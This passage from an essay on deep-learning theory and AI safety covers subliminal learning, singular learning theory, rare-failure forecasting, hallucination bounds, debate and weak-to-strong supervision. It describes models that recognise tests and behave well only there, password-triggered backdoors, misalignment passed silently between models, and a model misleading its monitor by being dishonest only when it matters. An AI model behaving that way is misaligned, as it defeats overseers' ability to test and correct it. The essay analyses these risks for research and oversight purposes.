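Cloud and collaborators also transmitted misalignment in this way. The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and the researchers proved a theorem that helps explain why.

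Suppose both models start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on that input therefore change by about JΔ. The student now takes one step of gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Since it also starts at θ₀, the difference it has to close is JΔ, and with learning rate η its weights change by

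step = η JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs were. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that made "cat" more probable, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make "cat" less probable.

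For example, suppose a model has two weights, and raising the second makes it favour cats more. The teacher's second weight rises by 0.1, so Δ = (0, 0.1). If the slopes on a list of numbers are J = (3, 1), the teacher's output on that list rises by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.03, 0.01). The second weight rises too, though less than the first. A student with different starting weights would have different slopes, and its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides cats, so its second weight could move either way.

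The theorem covers one small training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it does not guarantee anything about a long training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full run on a small network. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no meaning and trained the teacher only to recognise digits. The student learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would get 10%. Its updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

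*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer to the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share. In this analysis, the number of extra outputs limits how much can be transferred. Noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network.

In language models the effect is less robust. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. With a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves was:

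| Rank of the correction | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Transfer disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the test prompt called it Qwen. Small changes to the data also matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Most demonstrations have needed tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

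The theorem does not explain this fragility, because it applies to full fine-tuning too. It gives the direction of the first step but not the size of the final effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the optimiser also matters. Students trained with Adam acquired the trait reliably, while students trained with plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without acquiring it. This is another case of underspecification, since models that fit the same numbers about equally well gave different answers about animals. Cloud and collaborators found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A developer that trains a new model on the outputs of a closely related one therefore has some reason for caution, even if the outputs look clean.

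### Singular learning theory

A solution can also win when it fits the data slightly worse than a rival. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, describes when this happens in Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference does not pick one setting of the weights, as gradient descent does, but gives every setting a probability. After n training examples, the probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

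F ≈ nL + k ln n

L is the solution's average loss per example and k measures its complexity. A lower free energy means a higher probability.

The k term reflects the volume of parameter settings around a solution that fit the data almost as well. After n examples, only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the solution's still count. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solution, these settings span a width proportional to 1/√n in each direction. With d directions, their volume is proportional to n^(−d/2), so k = d/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the width shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and that direction adds ¼ to k instead of ½. A direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. Neural networks have many flat directions, so k can be far below half the number of parameters.

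Compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.011 and k = 10 to a complex one with a loss of 0.010 and k = 100:

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 202 | 1,021 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 1,215 | 2,151 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | 11,138 | 11,382 | Simple |
| 2,000,000 | 22,145 | 21,451 | Complex |

The simple and complex solutions are equally probable when 0.001n = 90 ln n, which happens at about 1.3 million examples. With only 10,000 more examples, the complex solution becomes about 10,000 times as probable as the simple one. The formula is an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms, so the figure of 1.3 million is rough.

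*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) applies this to alignment by supposing that the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is what the developers intended. The data then do specify the right behaviour, because the intended solution has the lowest loss, but with too few examples inference still favours the misaligned one. More or better tests during training would not necessarily help, since the two solutions differ by only 0.001 in loss.

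### Whether alignment depends on how data shape models

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but work differently inside, and therefore behave differently in new conditions. Developers align models mainly by choosing what the models learn from, which affects their internal workings only indirectly, and some data may favour simple and dangerous solutions. The paper concludes that making advanced AI safe requires understanding how patterns in data become structure in a model, and how that structure determines behaviour.

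The BERT experiment, among others, supports the first premise well. The second holds for most current methods, since instruction tuning uses chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences between answers. But the training method also affects the result. In the subliminal learning experiments, the same numbers had different effects depending on the optimiser and the rank of the correction. Nadaf prevented misalignment by changing the model's activations during training, without changing the data. A theory of how data shape models would therefore have to cover the training method as well.

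The claim about simple and dangerous solutions has weaker support because it applies a result about Bayesian inference to gradient descent. Bayesian inference weighs every region of weight space, whereas gradient descent follows one path and may never come near the most probable region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments by Liam Carroll and collaborators on transformers that learned regression tasks from prompts. During training, the transformers first approached a general method with a low estimated k, then moved to a memorised solution with a higher one, much as one would expect from the formula if training steps played the role of examples. This result is encouraging for the theory, but the models were small, the task was artificial, and the simple solution was the one that generalised.

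Nobody has shown that misaligned solutions are simpler, either. A full account of human values would be long, but a pretrained model already represents a great deal about helpful people, so fine-tuning may need to add little to select that behaviour. Nadaf searched the weight changes that had made his models misaligned for unusually flat directions, which would lower k, and found none. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as in an ordinary minimum, and about seven times as steeply overall as in random directions. He tested one model and did not compare the complexity of an aligned and a misaligned solution. Researchers can estimate k near a solution that training has found, but to make that comparison they would also need the solution it did not find.

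Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to their conclusion. The first is that trial and error may be enough. They reply that engineers built steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures. The comparison suggests that theory is useful in extreme conditions, but it does not establish that AI will need the particular theory they propose. The second objection is that the necessary understanding may be impossible to achieve, and they concede that this may turn out to be right.

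They also call reinforcement learning a challenge because the model helps to make its own training data, so they think a theory of such training would have to build on statistics for data that are not independent. They add that reinforcement learning can produce internal representations that are harder for people to interpret, which would make it more difficult to check what a model has learned.

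## How theory could bear on reliability and oversight

The gaps in theory would matter less for safety if developers could show by testing that a model is safe. The argument that they also need theory has three premises:

1. Tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe.
2. Theory can supply some of what tests cannot.
3. Developers and regulators could use what theory supplies.

Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes the view of Mikhail Belkin, the theorist who drew attention to double descent, that a mathematical theory of deep learning is "a prerequisite for managing risk" as society comes to rely on AI. He finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complex systems, or counter them in adversarial situations, without understanding their principles. By theory he means finding precise, measurable quantities and describing their patterns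 mathematically, as physicists do, not necessarily proving rigorous theorems.

Calling theory a prerequisite may be too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and clinical trials can show that a drug is safe enough without a complete theory of the body. But a drug stays the same after approval and cannot detect that it is in a trial, whereas developers release new AI models every few months, and these models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. How much we need theory therefore depends on how much we can learn from tests.

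### What tests leave open

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100,000, which is still 5% when p is 3 in 100,000. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only higher rates than that. The same calculation gives:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
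|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

Many failures are tolerable at these rates. If a model recommends 30,000 bad films, users will complain and the developer can fix the problem. But one set of working instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster. Developers can learn more from each test by making it harder than ordinary use, for example by hiring people to attack the model, but this helps only if the testers think of the right attacks.

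The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, AI agents investigated 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary uses, but recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Only 100 of 100,000 tests are then informative, and there is a 90% chance that the developer sees no misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment rose when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

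### Forecasts from the worst test results

A model that passes every test may have come close to failing some of them. Jones and colleagues measure how close with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour on any one try. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly not produce the behaviour in a single test, but it is much more worrying than a prompt with a probability of 1 in a trillion.

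Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the number of prompts one would need, on average, to find one that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

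If the line is right, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. This tenfold increase in prompts halves −ln p. Each further tenfold increase should halve it again, so the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a 1% chance and the worst of 100,000 a 10% chance. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

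The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution and estimate the slope from the test results.

They tested the method on two commercial Claude models and their base models, using prompts that asked how to make 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than only the worst. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look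 safer than it is.

Of the theory-based results, this one comes closest to a deployed system, but it still has limits. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the chance of a specific harmful sentence or keyword chosen in advance, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. The forecasts cover up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, so a developer with 1,000 test prompts could forecast behaviour over a million uses but not a billion. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. An attacker who learns from each attempt breaks that assumption, and so does a model that behaves well when it recognises a test. If a model is trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret password, the scores of prompts without the password would give no warning.

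### Estimates from inside the network

Someone who has a model's weights can use more than its answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, study how to estimate how often a model shows a precisely defined behaviour on inputs from a given source, even when the behaviour is too rare to show up in random samples. A million random inputs can't distinguish a behaviour with probability 10⁻¹⁰ from one with probability 10⁻²⁰, because almost certainly neither will appear.

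One solution is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the behaviour and then corrects for having made them more common. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is zero if the search finds nothing, which often happens with the rarest behaviours.

Wu and Hilton also proposed a method that works on activations. It splits each recorded list of activations into a part that points towards the unwanted output and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so 1,000 recordings yield a million combinations. Suppose the output requires an unusual part and an unusual remainder, each of which occurs once in 1,000 inputs. Even if the two never occur together in the sample, the method can combine them and estimate the probability of the output at 1 in a million.

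That estimate is right only if the two pieces are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find that the method removes simple correlations but leaves other kinds of dependence, and that it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Their alternative breaks the rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a set of activations, then repeatedly discards those furthest from producing the output and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. If each round keeps half the set and the output appears after 30 rounds, its estimated probability is about 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. The alterations follow a statistical model of typical activations, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

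Which method is better depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method did better on two of three models and about equally well on the third. The older method could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to raise false alarms.

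These methods are a long way from working on deployed systems. The three models had one, two and four layers, and the behaviour tested was choosing a particular token as the most likely next one. Deceiving a user may take thousands of tokens, and nobody has a formal test for it. One potential advantage over ordinary testing is that a developer could start from activations recorded on everyday inputs, so the model would have no artificial test to recognise.

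### Why some false statements are unavoidable

Theory can also show that a failure must happen under certain conditions. For example, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves a lower limit on how often language models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

Suppose the training data contain 100,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 20,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The share of items that appear once estimates the chance that the next item will be new, according to a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. About 20% of further statements from the same source would therefore give birthdays that are not in the training data. A model that reproduces the statistics of its source has to produce such statements at about the same rate. Nearly all of them will be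 false, because the model's training data don't contain the correct dates. This limit applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from patterns in the data.

Kalai and other co-authors generalised the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by relating writing true statements to recognising them. Let V be the number of true statements and E the number of plausible false ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements, drawn as in the training data, and half are false ones drawn at random. A language model can take the quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. If it gets a share m of the items wrong, then

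rate of false statements ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the data.

The formula comes from adding the probability of the false statements the model accepts to that of the false statements it rejects. Half the quiz items are true and half are false, so 2m is the share of false statements accepted plus the share of true ones rejected. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/E, so together their probability is at least the share of false statements accepted. If the rejected true statements make up a share r of the training data, the model must give all the statements it rejects a total probability of at least r − δ. The true ones account for at most V/E of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. At least r −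 V/E − δ must therefore belong to the false statements it rejects.

For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, V/E is about 0.3%. A well-calibrated model that got 10% of the quiz wrong would therefore produce false statements at least 19.7% of the time. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, which favors the model. It also needs δ to be small, and the paper argues that pretraining tends to make it so. This calibration requirement is weak, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability has δ = 0.

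*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studies the relationship in controlled experiments and points out that making a model's calibration worse can make the model more truthful. Engineers usually want a model's probabilities to match real frequencies, but for rare facts a good match may force the model to assign probability to statements that it has never seen and that may be false.

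The theorem covers a base model that always makes a statement, but the assistants people use can decline to answer. What a developer does after pretraining therefore also affects how often an assistant guesses when it does not know a fact, and the theorem gives no way to predict that effect.

The 2025 paper does propose a scoring change that developers could use at once. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". The proposed scoring deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and gives the model the value of t. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. This is a sensible reform,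 though it comes from elementary decision theory and needs no theory of neural networks.

### Debate between models

To count a model's false statements, someone must be able to recognize them, and people will not always be able to judge an advanced model's work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models debate the answer to a question in front of a human judge. One debater breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to challenge, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

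A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure. Suppose debater A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. B can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but B would have to factor the number to find the false claim, and no published method could do that in a reasonable time. B can only challenge a claim at random, and will lose 999 times in 1,000. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

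Jonah Brown-Cohen and collaborators address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, B gives each claim a probability, and A then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. In the example, B knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but not which one, so it can give each a probability of 99.9%. A does not know which claim is false either, so it cannot tell which estimate to attack.

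A dishonest B could abuse the same freedom. If all 1,000 claims are true and B gives each a probability of 99.9%, every estimate is almost right, but treating the claims as independent puts the chance that all of them are true at only 37%. Brown-Cohen and collaborators therefore assume that the honest side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates change slightly. With five claims, the same errors would lower the chance that all are true only to 99.5%. Given stable arguments, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. No one knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

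The proof describes what happens when both debaters play well, so it applies to trained models only if training gets close enough to that state. AISI's list of open problems includes whether learning theory could help detect when it has. As the section on training showed, theorists can rarely predict where gradient descent will end up even when the loss is fixed, and in a debate each model's improvement changes the other's task. The theorem is useful for designing experiments, but a developer could not yet cite it as evidence that a particular model is honest.

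### Weak supervisors and stronger students

People could also supervise a stronger model directly and hope that it does better than its supervisors. In 2023 Collin Burns and collaborators at OpenAI imitated this situation by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks and much better than its supervisor.

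Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur explained in 2024 how such a gain can arise. For squared error, and under conditions given below, they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

To see why, suppose the right answer is always 2x, and the student can learn only straight lines. If each of the supervisor's answers is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, at random with equal probability, the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.25. With enough examples, the student averages out the mistakes and learns 2x. Its disagreement with the supervisor is then 0.25 and its own error is zero, which matches the formula. If the supervisor instead answers 2.5x every time, the student can copy it perfectly, so the two never disagree and the student is no more accurate than the supervisor.

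The result is unusually practical because a developer can measure the disagreement without knowing the right answers. Its conditions are harder to check. The right answer must be among the functions that the student can learn, and any average of two such functions must be learnable too. The second condition holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, but not if it adjusts the whole network.

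The example also suggests that the approach will fail when human mistakes are systematic, because a capable model can learn a systematic mistake as easily as the truth. Human mistakes often are systematic, such as our preference for answers that flatter us. AISI includes weak-to-strong training among the methods that still need both experiments and theory to establish when they work and whether an adversary could exploit the remaining errors.

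### Average cases and worst cases

A guarantee can be correct and still cover the wrong quantity. The token-level bounds for LLaMA2 limit errors in predicting text, but a model can predict text well while giving harmful advice. In the theorem on hallucination, a wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong dose of medicine. The result on weak supervisors uses squared error, so many small mistakes count the same as one enormous mistake if the sum of their squares equals its square.

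Many guarantees also cover only the average case. According to AISI, protocols such as prover-estimator debate would secure a property like honesty in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε were 0.1%, a billion answers could include a million exceptions, and these could be the answers that matter most. A user attacking the model would search for them. A model with harmful goals could be dishonest only on the few occasions when it would be most useful, and its average honesty would still be high.

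Kush Varshney raised a related problem in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Learning theory describes the average loss over an unlimited number of cases, but a real system handles a limited number, and its actual losses can be much higher than the average. Suppose a system makes 100 irreversible decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. There is a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster, and if one occurs, the actual failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the theoretical average.

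Average-case guarantees are still useful if other safeguards catch the exceptions. If a model does something dangerous once in a million actions and a monitor misses 1% of these, about one action in 100 million is dangerous and gets through. This estimate assumes the two failures are independent, which is doubtful if a model capable of misleading its overseers can also mislead the monitor. AISI suggests checking proposed actions before a system carries them out, and letting the system decline when it is unsure. But when it declines, the overseers see fewer of its answers to difficult questions and have less to train it on.

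### Whether developers and regulators could use the results

Developers use theory when it gives them a number they need. They adopted μP because they can use it to calculate what learning rate to use in a large model. A forecast of rare failures could similarly help them decide whether to delay a release. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to divide computing power more efficiently among the models that search for such failures.

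Regulators have a harder task, because they first need precise claims to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests. She proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more evidence, in enough detail that other scientists can form their own views. This would help even without new theory, and it would also help theorists, who need measurements from the largest models to find out which of their quantities matter.

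Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of what a company can currently offer. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, an examination of how the models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Its listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A predictive theory would help with both questions.

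Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

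The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even with a good theory, a regulator would still need access, because most of the results above depend on assumptions about training data, calibration or convergence that only someone inside the company can check.

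A record of safe use can fill part of the gap. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR based some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of deployment without a major incident. Such a record covers far more cases than any test set, all from real use. But it accumulates only after release and includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data than the October review and again found that catastrophic risk from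 the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, developers will have to rely on safeguards or show that training did not give the models harmful goals. On the second point, Anthropic says in its report only that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A theory that replaced those words with a well-founded probability would be very valuable to a regulator, but no existing result can predict which goals a training process will produce.

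## Whether a theory is possible and would come in time to matter

A theory that predicted a model's goals would be valuable, but many capable researchers think that nobody will find one, that it would come too late, or that it would do more harm than good. Simon and colleagues reply to five common objections. Two other objections, about the history of engineering and about speeding up AI, also need answers.

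### Decades without a theory

Theorists have studied neural networks since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a mathematical neuron in 1943. They have learned which functions networks can represent and when simple learners are sure to succeed, yet Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares the field's predictions with those of physics. The law of gravity describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, whereas most predictions in deep learning hold only near the conditions in which researchers first saw the pattern. Researchers usually get successful results by starting with a system that works, changing something and seeing what happens.

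Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have worked well only recently, so earlier theorists had much less to measure. The field has since attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Major sciences have also usually taken several decades to develop.

How strongly past failure counts against a good theory depends on how likely past work was to find one if it exists. If someone starts with a 50% credence that a good theory exists, and past work had a 90% chance of finding it, the failure should lower that credence to 9%. If past work had only a 30% chance, the credence should fall to 41%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because theorists spent much of that time on results they could prove for any data, and had no large models to test their ideas on. The growth of the field is a weaker reply to the past failure, since continued failure by more people would be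 stronger evidence against a theory. The comparison with other sciences leaves out fields where no compact theory was found, and it implies that a theory would take a long time to develop.

Recent progress is more encouraging. In the past six years, theorists have worked out μP, the central flows at the edge of stability, and token-level bounds for language models.

### Toy models and language models

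The networks that theorists can solve exactly are often linear, with simple random inputs, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what they have to do with language models.

Simon and colleagues do not expect a complete theory of language models soon, but they point to theories of individual parts that are already useful. One example is data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Retraining the model without each example would take far too much computation. In 2023 Sung Min Park and collaborators instead treated the trained network as linear near its final weights, as in lazy training, which let them use a standard formula to estimate the effect of leaving an example out. They checked the estimates against networks retrained on random parts of the data. A developer could use such a method to look for the source of a habit like the goblin metaphors.

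Theory has also influenced optimisers. In 2018, Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published Shampoo, an optimiser with a guarantee for convex losses. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, but SOAP, the rival to Energy Conserving Descent, builds on Shampoo. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024, makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.

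Work on simple models therefore informs work on large ones, but most of these results make training cheaper or more stable, and only data attribution concerns what a model learns. Simon and colleagues add that finding the right basic objects can help distant fields, as the theory of electromagnetism helped radiology. Deep learning may not have found its basic objects yet, since researchers still disagree about what a feature is.

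### Low-level theory and high-level behaviour

OpenAI's loss figures are the best evidence for this objection, because a theory that predicted the loss perfectly would still not have predicted the abilities that came with it. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), the company's models showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8. At about 0.76, they began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

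Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of training could support interpretability, which could then explain behaviour, though most of this work has yet to be done. They also accept that the mathematics of training cannot settle questions of meaning by itself. Nobody can write down a formula that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why engineers train networks to do it, and a theory of training is just as unlikely to contain a variable for deception.

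Even so, low-level theory has sometimes explained high-level behaviour. The theorem on subliminal learning helps explain how a model can acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and the theorem on hallucination explains why a base model invents birthdays. Neither theorem required a mathematical definition of a cat or a birthday, because the behaviour followed from general facts about training. Theorists may find more results of this kind, but no one knows whether harmful goals also follow from such general facts.

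### Structure in the data

Some researchers think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. If every possible labelling of the data is equally likely, any method of guessing which of two labels a new example has will be right half the time, whatever it learned from the other examples. David Wolpert proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Networks do far better than chance on real data, so the data must have structure that the networks exploit.

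The choice of architecture often matters less than expected. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers recognise images about equally well when they are trained with the same computing power, data and methods. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ.

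Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both theories. The experiments on BERT and subliminal learning support this view, since models trained on the same data behaved differently depending on the random seed or the optimiser.

The objection is still a good guide to what theorists should work on. They often assume random inputs to make the mathematics easier, and they know few precise regularities of text. One is Zipf's law, by which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. It doesn't describe what makes one sentence follow from another.

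### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Simon and colleagues use steam engines and aeroplanes as examples of technology that came before its theory and later benefited from it. Sceptics can use the same history to argue that engineers manage well enough without theory. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first theory of an engine's efficiency until 1824. Nguyen writes that AI departs from the usual pattern, in which reliable technology emerges from theoretical understanding, but early steam power departed from it too.

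Carnot's theory showed that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency. In modern form, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂ can turn at most this share of the heat into work:

1 − T₂/T₁

With a condenser at 40 °C, the limit on efficiency is 16% for steam at 100 °C and 34% for steam at 200 °C. Engineers could therefore see the value of hotter steam before they built the engine, although hotter steam also meant higher pressure and more dangerous boilers.

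Thermodynamics did little to make those boilers safe. Exploding boilers killed many people on American steamboats, and in the 1830s the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem by experiment, as the historian John Burke described in 1966. In 1852 Congress required inspections, licensed engineers and pressure tests. For the test, an inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure above its working level, so that a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding. This history counts against Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who argue that engineers needed thermodynamics once pressures became dangerous.

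A boiler cannot detect that it is being tested, though, and its strength under water pressure is a fair guide to its strength under steam. Testing was a poor guide for the Comet, the first jet airliner. A section of its cabin survived more than 16,000 simulated flights, but two Comets broke up in 1954 after about 1,300 and 900 real ones. The engineers had first overloaded the test section to prove its strength. This stretched the metal around the corners of its openings, which made cracks form there more slowly than in the airliners. Recognising that the test result was misleading required an understanding of how metal stretches and cracks.

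The Wright brothers did not work entirely without theory either. They calculated lift from a formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The Wright brothers calculated lift with a formula that included a constant, k, known as the Smeaton coefficient. The accepted value of k was 0.005, but their measurements gave about 0.0033, so the old value overestimated lift by about half. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure the lift coefficients of small model wings. They flew in 1903, well before engineers had a practical theory of why wings produce lift. Developers of large neural networks use scaling laws in a similar way, fitting simple formulas to results from small networks and extending them to large ones.

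History thus supports the claim that engineering can go a long way without deep theory, but it gives less support to the claim that AI can do so safely. Steam engineers had a century to learn from explosions that killed the people nearby, while a failure of advanced AI could do worldwide damage before anyone could learn from it. In one way, though, the comparison is too pessimistic about the prospects for theory, because anyone who trains a network knows the exact rule that changes its weights, whereas Carnot thought heat was an indestructible fluid.

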